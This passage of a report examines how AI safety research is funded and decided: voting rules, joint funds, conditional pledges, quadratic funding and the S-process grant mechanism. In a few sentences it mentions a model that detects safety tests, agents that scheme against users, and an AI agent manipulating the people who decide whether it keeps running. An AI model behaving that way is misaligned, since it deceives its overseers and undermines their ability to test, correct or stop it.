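| Slow and serious, such as setting a minimum share for safety research | 2,500/n | n | 50 | 100 |
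| Fast and minor, such as who uses idle chips tonight | 100/n | 25n | 2 | 100 |
| Fast and serious, such as whether to halt a dangerous training run | 2,500/n | 25n | 10 | 500 |

The emergency calls for the same 10 people as the original example but costs 25 times as much. It would be cheaper for a large group to agree on the rules in advance and let a few people apply them. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, Buchanan and Tullock note that putting one person in charge eliminates bargaining but leaves everyone else exposed to that person's choices. They expect a rule that lets any member act for the whole group to be worse than appointing a single decision-maker. Frontier AI without regulation somewhat resembles such a rule, since any one lab can start a training run that puts everybody at risk.

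These examples assume that decision costs rise in a straight line as more people must agree, which understates the cost of unanimity. When everyone has to agree, each person can hold out for most of the gains, so Buchanan and Tullock expect bargaining costs to rise steeply as the rule approaches unanimity. They would still accept a rule close to unanimity where a decision could severely harm individuals. Their example is a zoning board that needs the consent of nearly all the neighbours before it changes how an owner may use a plot of land.

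A unanimity rule protects people from a serious AI accident only if the default, meaning what happens when the board can't agree, is safe. If a board must agree unanimously before a dangerous training run can go ahead, one worried member can stop it. But one lab's representative can block a slowdown if that also requires unanimous consent. Even with a safe default, the rule protects only the people represented on the board.

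### Dividing resources when people disagree about risk

Discussion should narrow disagreements about risk when somebody has relevant evidence and can explain it, but it may not help when people interpret the same evidence in opposite ways. If a model behaves well in every safety test, one person may conclude that it is safe and another that it can detect when it is being tested. Austen-Smith and Feddersen's theorem assumes that everyone agrees which option each piece of evidence favours, and they acknowledge that people often interpret evidence to fit their hopes. Strong opinions may also undo the benefits of putting options on one line. Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy found that discussion among strongly biased participants can leave a group with irrational preferences, according to a summary by PoliSciData.

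Much then depends on what the group has to decide. If several research fields compete for a fixed budget and each cares only about its own share, there is no single line on which they could all arrange the options. Suppose three fields start with a third of the money each. Two can vote to split it all between themselves, but the field they left out can then offer one of them 60 percent and keep 40. The field that now has nothing can make a better offer to the one with 40, and this can go on forever. Requiring unanimity would stop the cycle, but each field could then veto any loss, so the original split would survive however wasteful it was.

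A group choosing one number, such as the share of compute for safety research, is more likely to reach a compromise near the median. Suppose three people favour 5, 10 and 40 percent because they disagree about the chance of a catastrophe. The median is 10 percent, and it would still be 10 if the most worried person wanted 90. Unlike Samuelson's rule of adding up everyone's benefits, the median doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If each person's loss grows with the square of the distance from their favourite, the total loss is smallest at the average, about 18 percent. But using the average would give people a reason to exaggerate. The person who wants 40 percent could ask for 100 and raise the result to about 38.

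## Joint funds of companies, foundations and governments

Donors who disagree about how dangerous AI is can still pay for the same research. In a joint fund, they combine their money and agree on a way to choose projects, so they don't each have to review every application. Several joint funds now exist for AI, but the ones that pay for technical safety research have very little money compared with the companies that contribute to them.

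### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund began in October 2023 and has raised just over $10 million, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund*. The money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, three philanthropic organisations (the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences) and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The four companies also founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI safety.

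The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so the companies' own association manages a fund that pays outsiders to test the companies' models. Researchers who hope for a second grant now have more reason to worry about upsetting the companies, although nothing suggests that the Forum has steered money away from unfavourable findings.

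In its first round of grants, in April 2024, the AI Safety Fund invited particular researchers to develop methods for testing the capabilities and risks of frontier models. It would fund only research on deployed versions of models, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This restriction helps companies protect their secrets, but it excludes models that a lab uses only internally, where some dangers may appear first.

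The second round was an open competition covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI agents and synthetic content. It drew more than 100 proposals, and 11 winners shared over $5 million, or roughly $450,000 each on average, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Apollo Research is building monitors to catch AI agents that scheme against their users, and Morgan State University is comparing how well people do cybersecurity work with and without AI tools. The fund has also supported work that is close to a pure public good. It helped pay for the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio developed to find out whether models could help someone do dangerous work with viruses, according to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*.

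The last call for proposals closed in January 2025, and the Forum announced the winners that December, though some had probably received their money earlier. The Forum says it chose them through a "rigorous review process" but does not name the reviewers or say whether a company can block a grant. Researchers could suggest topics through a form, but neither they nor the public seem to have a vote.

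The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation gave away $73.5 million in 2024, about seven times what the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its backers since 2023. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends $10 million on compute in a little over two hours. The Forum plans to use "the remaining funds" for narrow projects on urgent problems, which suggests that the partners don't plan to add more money soon.

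### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project started in July 2025 with £15 million from several governments, companies and foundations. OpenAI, Microsoft, an Australian government department and others joined later, bringing the total to £27 million (about $36 million), according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

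Applicants began with a short form that allowed 500 words on the problem, 500 on the timetable and 200 on the budget. Research sponsors at the UK AI Security Institute checked whether each idea was relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team could deliver it. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), a proposal had to pass on all five counts. Each shortlisted team then spent a few weeks improving its proposal with a sponsor. Sponsors did not sit on the assessment panel, so that they couldn't argue for proposals they had helped to write. The panel made recommendations, and a selection board decided.

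The short form probably saved a great deal of work. If the form took two days and a full application took ten more, the unsuccessful teams spent about 1,900 working days in total, or 70 for each £1 million awarded. The equivalent figure for the institute's Systemic Safety Grants was about 700 days per £1 million, also assuming ten days for a full application.

Each funder may score applications by its own criteria, and the UK AI Security Institute and its partners can remove applicants who fail their background checks, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. This makes it easier for a government and a company with different aims to join the same fund. But a project that every funder likes fairly well and none likes best could still miss out.

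OpenAI says it chose not to use this influence. It gave $7.5 million, about 0.02 percent of its 2025 costs. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* describes the money as paying for more of the projects reviewers had already vetted, without affecting which projects were selected.

Outside experts advise on the direction of the project's research. According to the UK AI Security Institute, they include Yoshua Bengio, who also founded LawZero, a non-profit that won a grant. The advisers' published role does not include choosing grant recipients, and the institute's rules provide for conflicts of interest. But the field is so small that the people best able to advise a fund are often those who might apply to it.

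The UK AI Security Institute expected to open another round in summer 2026. On its web page *The Alignment Project*, it later described a similar programme that year as unlikely, though it still planned other academic grants. A research team that needs five years of support can't count on a joint fund whose partners decide for each round whether to continue.

### Current AI and Humanity AI

The largest joint funds mostly pay for things other than technical safety research. Current AI, a partnership of governments, technology companies and foundations, started with $400 million and aims to raise $2.5 billion over five years, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *New Partnership to Promote Public Interest AI*. It supports open and accountable AI that serves the public, including better access to data in fields such as health care. Granted AI, a grants listing service, says Current AI awards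 much of its funding through partnerships and direct contact rather than open competition. If so, an unknown group with a good idea would find it harder to get funding from Current AI than from the Alignment Project.

Humanity AI is a five-year, $500 million effort by ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mellon, that focuses on how AI affects work, education, democracy and culture. According to the Omidyar Network, one of the ten, a separate organisation, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors, manages a pooled fund, and the partners also make grants from their own portfolios in areas they have agreed on.

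The pooled fund initially committed a little over $18 million, according to the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants*. Ten organisations got $500,000 each, and $3 million went to a project that will bring people together in libraries to discuss how communities can influence AI. The other $10 million is for an open call, with grants of $75,000 to $1 million for work led by the people AI affects. Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* (2026) gives the example of educators who convene a deliberative assembly to write AI guidelines for schools. Research-only projects don't qualify.

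| Fund | Money | Who chooses projects | Who can block one | Vote for recipients or the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Frontier Model Forum, after a review | Unclear | None announced |
| Alignment Project | £27 million | Selection board, advised by a panel | Institute and partners, after background checks | None announced |
| Current AI | $400 million at launch | Unclear | Unclear | None announced |
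| Humanity AI | $500 million over five years | Each foundation for its own grants, Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors for the pool | Each foundation, for its own grants | None announced |

Humanity AI's open call comes closest to sharing power, because communities design the projects. But the foundations chose the subjects and the total funding before anyone applied.

### How far communities shape the OpenAI Foundation's grants

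The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, has asked outsiders for advice but made the decisions itself. In 2025 OpenAI appointed a commission to advise it on its charitable work, and announced a $50 million fund for community organisations soon after the commission reported. A second $50 million followed in October 2026, for 163 non-profits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The foundation drew on "feedback from communities" when it chose that round's three priorities (community services, the arts and local journalism), according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

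Recipients have more power once they receive the money. The grants are unrestricted, so a legal aid office can spend its share on staff or software, and it doesn't have to use OpenAI's products. This moves part of the allocation to people with local knowledge, much as Hayek recommended, but only after the foundation has chosen those people.

In a newer programme, the OpenAI Foundation lets another funder choose the recipients. It and the Rockefeller Foundation are offering $50 million for projects that use AI to improve city services. A Rockefeller affiliate makes the grants and sets the amounts, according to Nonprofit Brief's *Cities Deliver AI Grants* (2026). Applicants need a city as a partner but can't pass any of the grant on to it. Like the community grants, this money is for using AI, and none of it is specifically for reducing the risk of a catastrophe.

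### Why voluntary contributions stay low

Suppose four companies each value a safety fund of G million dollars at 2√(10G) million dollars. One more dollar in the fund is then worth √(10/G) dollars to each company. A company that considers only its own benefit will give until that figure falls to 1, which happens when the fund holds $10 million. No such company will add more after that, regardless of who paid the $10 million.

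Samuelson's condition counts all four companies' benefits:

4 × √(10/G) = 1, so G = 160.

If the companies pay equal shares, each gains $17.5 million from the $10 million fund (a $20 million benefit minus a $2.5 million payment) and would gain $40 million from the $160 million fund ($80 million minus $40 million). This invented example illustrates how a fund can stay far smaller than its own backers would like, but it isn't evidence that the real AI Safety Fund should be 16 times larger.

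The model also predicts that a gift from one donor will displace gifts from others. If a foundation gives $4 million, the companies cut their total from $10 million to $6 million. Real donors behave differently. The Alignment Project attracted another £12 million after it had raised £15 million, although the model would predict less giving. A company may want credit for contributing, or good relations with the British government, and it gets neither by free riding. A shortlist of vetted projects also makes giving easier.

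### Conditional pledges

A company can protect itself against free riders by pledging money on the condition that others pay too. Suppose each of the four companies pledges $40 million, to be refunded unless the fund reaches $160 million. The table gives one company's net gain in millions of dollars, assuming a failed deal leaves the companies with the old $10 million fund.

| What the other three companies do | It pays $40 million | It refuses |
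|---|---|---|
| Pay $40 million each regardless | 40 | 69 |
| Pay $40 million each only if it does | 40 | 17.5 |

If the others pay regardless, a company does better by refusing, because it still benefits from a $120 million fund without contributing. The condition removes that option. Companies don't have to become more generous or trust each other, as long as somebody holds the money and enforces the refund.

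Pledges can still fail because everybody expects them to. *Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) reviews several remedies from earlier research. One, proposed by Robertas Zubrickas, pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the total falls short. Somebody who expects failure then has a reason to pledge, and if enough people do, the project goes ahead and nobody collects the bonus. Another gives people larger rewards for pledging early, so that they don't all wait to see what others do.

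Haggling is harder to prevent. One of the four companies could offer only $20 million and tell the others to pay the remaining $140 million. The others might give in, because they would each pay about $47 million and gain $33 million, which is still better than $17.5 million. Next time, every company would want to be the one that held out. If one company won't join on any terms, the other three could still agree on a $90 million fund and gain $30 million each, but the outsider would gain $60 million.

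Labs could also make conditional promises about pacing. These depend much more on inspection than pledges of money do, because a third party can hold $40 million until everyone has paid but cannot hold a lab's restraint in the same way.

### Matching

Matching makes a donor's own dollar go further. If a sponsor adds m dollars for every dollar the companies give, each company keeps giving until

(1 + m) × √(10/G) = 1, so G = 10(1 + m)².

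With one-for-one matching, the fund grows from $10 million to $40 million. The companies pay $20 million of that, twice as much as they did without the match. Three-for-one matching increases the fund to $160 million, but the sponsor has to supply $120 million of it. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which pays for work on AI risk, also makes matching pledges.

The companies could also match each other's contributions without a sponsor. If each adds a dollar whenever another company gives one, any dollar brings in three more, and the fund again reaches $160 million, with each company paying $40 million. Both versions depend on a believable threat to withhold the matching money. If everyone knows that the sponsor will give the full amount anyway, the match doesn't affect how much the companies give.

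### Quadratic funding

Joint funds need somebody to read proposals and argue about them. Quadratic funding replaces the argument with a formula. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed it with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. People donate to whichever projects they like, and a sponsor tops up each project's donations to

F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²,

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual contributions. If 100 donors give $1 each, the square roots add up to 100 and the project gets $10,000, of which the sponsor pays $9,900. If one donor gives $100, the square root is 10 and the project gets $100, with nothing from the sponsor. Both projects raised the same amount, but one of them has 100 people who value it.

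The square roots solve the free-rider problem exactly, at least on paper. Let S be the sum of the square roots. An extra dollar from donor i raises the project's funding by S/√cᵢ, so a donor who values the project's last dollar at MBᵢ keeps giving until

MBᵢ × S/√cᵢ = 1, or MBᵢ = √cᵢ/S.

Summing this over all donors gives MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = 1, which is Samuelson's condition. In the four-company example, each company would give $10 million and the sponsor would add $120 million, for a total of $160 million. Donors don't have to state what the fund is worth to them, because their donations reveal it.

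The efficiency result requires a sponsor with unlimited funds. In practice the sponsor sets aside a fixed sum, and the formula only determines each project's share. Suppose project A has 100 donors of $1 and project B has 10 donors of $10. Under the formula, the matches would be $9,900 and $900. If the sponsor has only $1,080, A gets $990 and B gets $90. Each donation then attracts much less matching money than it would under the full formula, so donors have less reason to give and the proof of efficiency no longer holds.

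### False identities and collusion

A donor with $100 can get a project $10,000 by opening 100 accounts and giving $1 from each. If the donor also runs the project, they get back their $100 plus $9,900 of the sponsor's money. Real people can also coordinate to do this, for example if a project's leader gives 100 friends $1 each to donate.

Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has given out tens of millions of dollars using quadratic funding since 2019. It has had to fight abuse by donors with fake accounts and by friends who coordinate their donations. It introduced identity checks, in which donors collect evidence that they are real and distinct people. These checks help against fake accounts but don't stop friends from coordinating.

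The sponsor's payment also equals the sum of 2√(cᵢcⱼ) over every pair of donors. With 100 donors of $1 there are 4,950 pairs, and each adds $2, which makes the $9,900. To counter collusion, a sponsor can therefore reduce the payment for any pair who keep backing the same projects or who belong to the same social groups. But honest specialists also tend to agree, so thirty safety researchers who all support the same five projects because they think those are the best would look a lot like colluders.

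Gitcoin's experience shows that people will use the formula and that a platform can keep it running under attack. It is much weaker evidence that the formula achieves more with the same money than a good panel would, since nobody ran the same rounds with both.

### Quadratic funding and AI safety

Quadratic funding is probably a poor way to choose between technical safety projects. It measures how many people value a project and how much, but most donors can't tell whether a new test for deception works. It also gives donors no chance to share what they know, so a flaw that only one of them has heard about would barely affect the result. It would be better suited to choices that depend on what people want, such as which public services should get AI tools first.

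Chandra and colleagues propose using the formula differently, to help allocate compute. People affected by a company's deployed AI agent would contribute a special currency for or against letting it run. In their example, five supporters contribute 4 units each and one objector contributes 36. The supporters contribute only 20 in total, but the formula raises this to 100 and leaves the objector's contribution at 36, so the agent can run. The more its support exceeds the opposition, the more compute it gets, up to a ceiling that safety evaluators set separately. Chips would enforce the decision by running the agent only with a signed licence.

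The scheme is still a mathematical model, and it assumes someone else has already dealt with fake identities and collusion. Unlike a bridge or other ordinary public good, an AI agent might manipulate the people who decide whether it keeps running. Chandra and colleagues regard this risk as the main open problem. They exclude catastrophic and irreversible harms from the scheme and would leave those to the safety ceiling, which no amount of support can raise.

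## The S-process: a panel of advisers dividing one donor's money for AI risk reduction

Unlike quadratic funding, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-process (the S stands for "simulation") combines a formula with discussion. A small panel of advisers, called recommenders, reads the same applications, debates them and rates them numerically. Software then turns the ratings into grants. In the main rounds since 2024, all the money has come from one donor, Jaan Tallinn, who also gave to the AI Safety Fund. The fund distributed about $2 million in late 2019, according to its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*, and recommended more than $34 million in 2025.

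### How a round works

An applicant first seeks a speculation grant from a speculator, someone whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund trusts to approve smaller grants quickly. Most applicants who are approved get the money within a month. Only a speculation grant guarantees an application a place in the next round. More than 95 percent of the applications that recommenders evaluated in past rounds had one, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's guide to its 2026 rounds. The fund later subtracts the speculation grant from the amount the panel recommends. If the panel recommends less than the applicant has already received, the applicant keeps the difference.

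The funders agree on four to twelve recommenders for each round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *S-Process for making grant recommendations*. In 2021 Tallinn listed people he thought would do the job well, then chose the group using a few rules of thumb and some randomness. He wanted varied perspectives and a mix of new and returning members.

Recommenders look through the list of applicants and declare their own conflicts of interest, which the panel votes on at its first meeting. A recommender with a conflict can answer questions about the applicant but can't otherwise join the discussion or give the applicant any money.

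Each recommender then enters a marginal value function for each applicant, which describes how much good the next dollar would do at every level of funding. In 2021 this took three numbers: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and how sharply the line between those points curves. If the line is straight, the value of the next dollar is

v(x) = v₀ × (1 − x/m),

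where x is what the applicant has received so far, v₀ is the value of its first dollar and m is the most it could use. With v₀ at 10 and m at $400,000, the next dollar is worth 5 once the applicant has $200,000. Recommenders could also enter a curve for an imaginary applicant called "hold", which returned money to the funders for later rounds.

The recommenders keep revising these curves as they read, interview applicants and talk to each other. The 2021 panel held four long meetings. They choose topics by approval voting, in which each person votes for as many as they like, and the software helps them find the applicants they disagree about. The fund locks everyone's numbers at the end of the last meeting.

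Tallinn also enters value functions, but his are for recommenders. He might place a high value on the first $1 million that one recommender directs and a lower value on the second million, because he would rather have someone else direct it. In 2021 the most influential recommender directed about twice as much money as the least influential.

The software can then simulate the grants that any combination of budgets would produce. In 2026, Oliver Habryka, who helped develop the process, told Austin Chen of the grants platform Manifund that having the funder decide last is important. Tallinn can see where another million dollars would go before he commits it, and he can withdraw if the recommenders' reasoning looks poor.

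Tallinn can also depart from the process's recommendations. In late 2023 the process recommended $223,000 for the Tegmark group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but he had already given the group $1 million on his own (Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2023).

### The allocation rule

The Survival and Flourishing Fund describes the algorithm as "taking turns distributing funding recommendations from each Recommender in succession". The recommenders don't vote on grants, and the main rule doesn't average their scores. In 2021 each turn moved $1,000. On each recommender's turn, the software gives the money to whichever applicant ranks highest on that recommender's curves at that point, and it continues until the money runs out. Money from one recommender also moves an applicant along everyone else's curves, so an applicant that has nearly all it can use stops receiving more.

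Suppose the panel has $50,000 to divide and two recommenders, Ana and Ben, with equal influence. Ana values project X at 10 per dollar and Ben values it at 0. Both value project Y at 6 per dollar, and either project could use the whole sum without its value per dollar falling.

| Method | Project X | Project Y |
|---|---|---|
| Separate budgets, as in the S-process | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| Averaged values | $0 | $50,000 |

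With separate budgets, Ana's half goes to X and Ben's half to Y. If the software averaged their values instead, X would score 5 and Y 6, so Y would get all the money. By those averages, separate budgets are less efficient, producing 5.5 of value per dollar instead of 6. Each recommender equalises marginal values within their own share, but nothing equalises them between recommenders.

The case for separate budgets is that Ana's 10 and Ben's 6 may not be on the same scale. If the software averaged them, Ana could raise her score for X from 10 to 13, which would lift its average to 6.5 and win it the whole $50,000. With separate budgets, she would gain nothing by exaggerating, because X was already her first choice. Ben may also have given X a 0 only because he had no time to look into it, and averaging would then count that 0 against X.

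However, separate budgets create a different incentive to misreport values. Suppose Ana and Ben have $24,000 each. Both value a shared project at 10 per dollar, but it can use only $24,000. Each also has a favourite project that they value at 6 per dollar and the other values at 0. If both are honest, they each pay $12,000 towards the shared project and spend the rest on their favourites. Either could instead pretend to see no value in the shared project and leave the other to pay for it. The table shows how much Ana values each result, in thousands.

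| | Ben is honest | Ben hides his interest |
|---|---|---|
| **Ana is honest** | 312 | 240 |
| **Ana hides her interest** | 384 | 144 |

If Ben is honest, Ana does best by hiding her interest in the shared project. But if Ben is hiding his, she does better by paying for the project herself than by letting it go unfunded. So each would like to hold back first. Habryka wants the funder to watch for recommenders who hide their interest and give them less money. That may work on a panel of twelve people who hope to be invited back, but only if Tallinn notices what they are doing.

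### The 2025 round

Twelve people served as recommenders in 2025, six of them in the Main Track. Three were in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to prevent AI from concentrating authority, and three in the Fairness Track, which looks for ways to use AI to help people with little power. They recommended $34.33 million in total, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025).

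| Source of recommendation | Fund's estimate beforehand | Recommended | Average per recommender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track (6 people) | $6–12 million | $14.97 million | $2.5 million |
| Freedom Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $13.99 million | $4.7 million |
| Fairness Track (3 people) | $2–4 million | $1.8 million | $0.6 million |
| Synthetic mean | None given | $3.58 million | Not applicable |

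The synthetic mean is a simulated recommender. The software creates it by averaging everyone's value functions with equal weight, then uses it to allocate only about a tenth of the money. So the fund now uses both methods from the example with Ana and Ben.

The methods can treat the same organisation very differently, as they did with two recipients, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and FAR AI. MIRI has argued for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction. FAR AI is a non-profit that does technical safety research.

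| Recipient | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Synthetic mean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 | $1,607,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 | $919,000 |

MIRI got 97 percent of its money from the three Freedom recommenders and nothing from the mean. FAR AI got 74 percent of its money from the mean and $10,000 from the Freedom recommenders. MIRI probably had a few strong supporters, while FAR AI was broadly popular. But the zero from the mean doesn't show that the average recommender thought MIRI worthless, because once the Freedom recommenders had given it $1.56 million, another dollar for MIRI may have looked less valuable than a dollar elsewhere.

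Many projects were recommended because a few people strongly supported them. Of the 88 recommendations on the published list, only 31 included any money from the mean, and 30 came entirely from a single track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says it prefers projects that at least one recommender is excited about to projects that everybody quite likes. Recommenders who object to a grant can publicly disown it but can't stop it. At least two publicly disowned the $667,000 recommendation for the company Ovelle Bio.

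The fund also ran the simulation with hypothetical extra money, to show other donors where their gifts might help. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, would have received $220,000 more from an extra $5 million and $1.21 million more from an extra $15 million. MIRI would have received only $160,000 from the larger sum, which fits the idea that its supporters had already given it most of what they thought it could use well. A conventional panel that produced only a list of winners couldn't have given donors these estimates.

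For 2026 the fund expected to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. It kept the three tracks and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders and between $2 million and $4 million in funding. It planned to announce the main recommendations in September and the rest by the end of November.

### Matching pledges

About $9.7 million of the 2025 recommendations was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from other people. Each recipient chooses a deadline and a matching rate of between 25 cents and $4 from Tallinn for each dollar from outside.

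To claim a pledge of P dollars at a matching rate of r, a recipient must raise P/r dollars from other donors. MIRI's pledge of $1,392,000 was matched one for one, so it had to raise the same amount. FAR AI chose a rate of 25 cents for each dollar raised and had to raise nearly $2.9 million to claim its full $719,000. The Flourishing Future Foundation chose three dollars for each dollar raised and needed $90,000 to claim $270,000. Across the 29 pledges on the published list, recipients had to raise about $15.4 million to claim $8.83 million.

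An applicant that chooses a low rate, such as 25 cents per dollar donated, can win a larger pledge, because the algorithm gives applicants credit for the outside money a pledge would bring in. But the applicant also takes a bigger risk of losing the pledge, and it has less to offer donors, since a $1 gift to FAR AI brings in only 25 cents more.

The pledges should make recipients less dependent on Tallinn, which is one of the fund's aims. It is less clear whether they increase total spending on AI safety. A donor who gives to MIRI to unlock the match may give that much less to another safety group without a match, in which case the only added money is Tallinn's. Measuring the effect would require knowing what donors would have given without the match, and the published totals don't show that.

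### What recommenders criticise

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has served as a recommender four times, first in 2021. After that first round, he complained mainly about what the process rewards. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) still considers the general part of that critique highly relevant.

One reward is for asking for more money. Suppose a recommender's budget runs out when the best remaining use of a dollar is worth t. With a straight-line value function, an applicant receives

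x = m × (1 − t/v₀).

If an applicant's first dollar is worth 10 and t is 5, it gets half of what the recommender thinks it could use. An applicant that could really use $200,000 therefore gets $100,000 if it says so, but the full $200,000 if it persuades the recommender that it could use $400,000. Recommenders can bend the curve to correct for this, but Mowshowitz thought they corrected for it only partly. Basing grants on how much an organisation could use also pushes organisations to grow, because one that saves its grant for later looks as if it didn't need the money.

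Applicants also do better if recommenders can quickly see how their work is supposed to help. A plan to write policy papers on AI safety sounds familiar and gets some credit even if nobody is sure the papers will change anything. A strange project with a small chance of a huge success is harder to explain and makes the applicant look less competent when it fails.

Personal connections help applicants. Insiders hear about the fund and learn how to apply, and recommenders short of time rely on their existing opinion of an organisation or on a friend's. In the 2021 round, most of the money went to groups that openly identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, although the fund has no formal tie to it. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with much of that movement, thought its framework had largely captured the round, but he praised the other recommenders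 for their honesty and effort.

Mowshowitz also worried about harmful projects. Because one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get a project funded, it has little effect if the others find the project dull or dangerous. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of 12 recommenders has a 5 percent chance of mistaking it for an excellent one. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them funds it is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 percent. Under majority rule the chance would be close to zero. He suggested letting recommenders enter negative values, and paying first for projects that most of them would fund, so that they needn't worry about using up their own budgets on a shared favourite.

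The Survival and Flourishing Fund has since changed the process. In 2021 a recommender who objected to a grant could keep it off the public list, until the panel unanimously gave up that right in favour of transparency. By late 2023 the fund was marking disputed grants with an asterisk instead. In 2024 it added the specialised tracks and used the synthetic mean, according to its *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024). It has also introduced preliminary screening of applications and better software, including AI tools.

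Recommenders used to be short of good projects to fund, and now they are short of time to evaluate them. According to Mowshowitz, any recommender given the whole budget in 2021 would have returned part of it, but in 2026 he could have recommended vastly more than the round had to spend. More than 200 applications remained in 2026 after the preliminary screening, and the fund allots each recommender 30 hours, which allows at most nine minutes per application if the recommender spends no time in meetings. Mowshowitz has consistently spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more, and still felt badly short of time. With so little time per applicant, recommenders probably rely on reputation at least as much as they did in 2021.

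Another 2026 recommender, in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), called the process slow and unpleasant for both applicants and recommenders, but guessed that its grants achieved more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. That is mild criticism of the grants, but if the guess is right, a $34 million round could be wasting the equivalent of several million dollars.

Habryka criticised the people who run the fund. He told Chen that a small board sets rules that narrow what recommenders can support. In 2026, he said, the fund suddenly stopped speculation grants to advocacy organisations, which left about 25 groups waiting for money they had been counting on. He guessed that between $3 million and $10 million was delayed. He also complained that every recommender has to read every application, but the fund's guide requires only a skim. Habryka has an interest in the matter,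 since he was about to start a rival platform and the fund had recommended $1.3 million for his organisation a year earlier.

### Opening the process to more donors

Habryka's platform, Lightcone Commons, opened in July 2026. It keeps the value curves and the simulation but lets any number of donors take part. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) listed eight tentative funders for the first round. Tallinn pledged $10 million on the condition that others put in another $10 million. The other seven planned to give about $14 million between them, including roughly $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

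When several donors want to support the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets for the round. Suppose one donor has $3 million and would fund a project up to $100,000, while another has $1 million and would fund it up to $150,000. The larger donor pays $75,000 of the first $100,000 and the smaller donor pays $25,000. The smaller donor then pays the last $50,000 alone. This removes the advantage of waiting for somebody else to give first, but a donor can still gain by understating how much they like a project.

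The platform also lets evaluators, its name for recommenders, ignore applications outside their field, which addresses the shortage of time. It pays them 2 percent of the money they direct, or $40,000 on $2 million. The fee rewards good evaluators if donors can recognise good judgement, but it also gives every evaluator a reason to recommend spending money that would be better saved. By November Lightcone Commons had settled its first round of grants.

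### Whether discussion improves grant panels

Busy people spend hours in S-process meetings, so it matters whether the meetings lead to better grants. Nobody seems to have tested this for the S-process. Researchers have tested it for panels that award scientific grants, and the results are unfavorable to discussion.

In *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*, Fogelholm and colleagues (2012) randomly divided 30 reviewers between two panels and had both assess the same 65 proposals. On each panel, two reviewers scored a proposal separately before the panel discussed it and gave a final score. Agreement between the two panels' final scores was 0.23, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was also 0.23 when the two reviewers' scores from before the discussion were averaged instead.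 The estimate for the averages was imprecise, so discussion may have helped or hurt somewhat, but there was no sign of a large benefit.

Individual reviewers agree even less. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier et al., 2018), 43 experienced reviewers assessed 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than their scores for different ones. This was a hard test because the NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications, and reviewers might agree more easily about which proposals are bad.

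The same research group had earlier watched four panels discuss a common set of NIH applications. *Your comments are meaner than your score* (2017) found that members of each panel agreed more after discussion, but the four panels agreed less with each other. Members of such a panel would feel that they had found the right answer, even though another panel had reached a different one.

These experiments measure agreement, but two panels can disagree and both choose well. *Big Names or Big Ideas* (Li and Agha, 2015) measured results instead, using more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. After controlling for applicants' past publications, earlier grants and institutions, it found that grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15 percent fewer citations and 7 percent fewer publications. Panels therefore seem to know something that an applicant's record doesn't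 show. But the data cover only funded applications, and they can't separate the effect of discussion from the effect of reviewers reading the proposals on their own. Fang and colleagues (2016) reanalysed the grants with the best scores and found that the scores were poor at predicting which of those would be most productive. Panels may be able to tell strong proposals from average ones but not to rank the strong ones.

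A Swiss trial suggests that panel meetings are most worth the time for applications that are neither very strong nor very weak. *Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri et al., 2021) compared official decisions on 134 fellowship applications with those that two panel members' scores would have produced without a meeting. The decisions matched in 87 percent of cases. They almost always matched for very strong and very weak applications, which the official process also decided without discussion, but only 73 percent of the time for applications the panel had discussed. Dropping the meetings would have halved the cost of evaluation. The trial can't show which decisions were better where the two methods differed.

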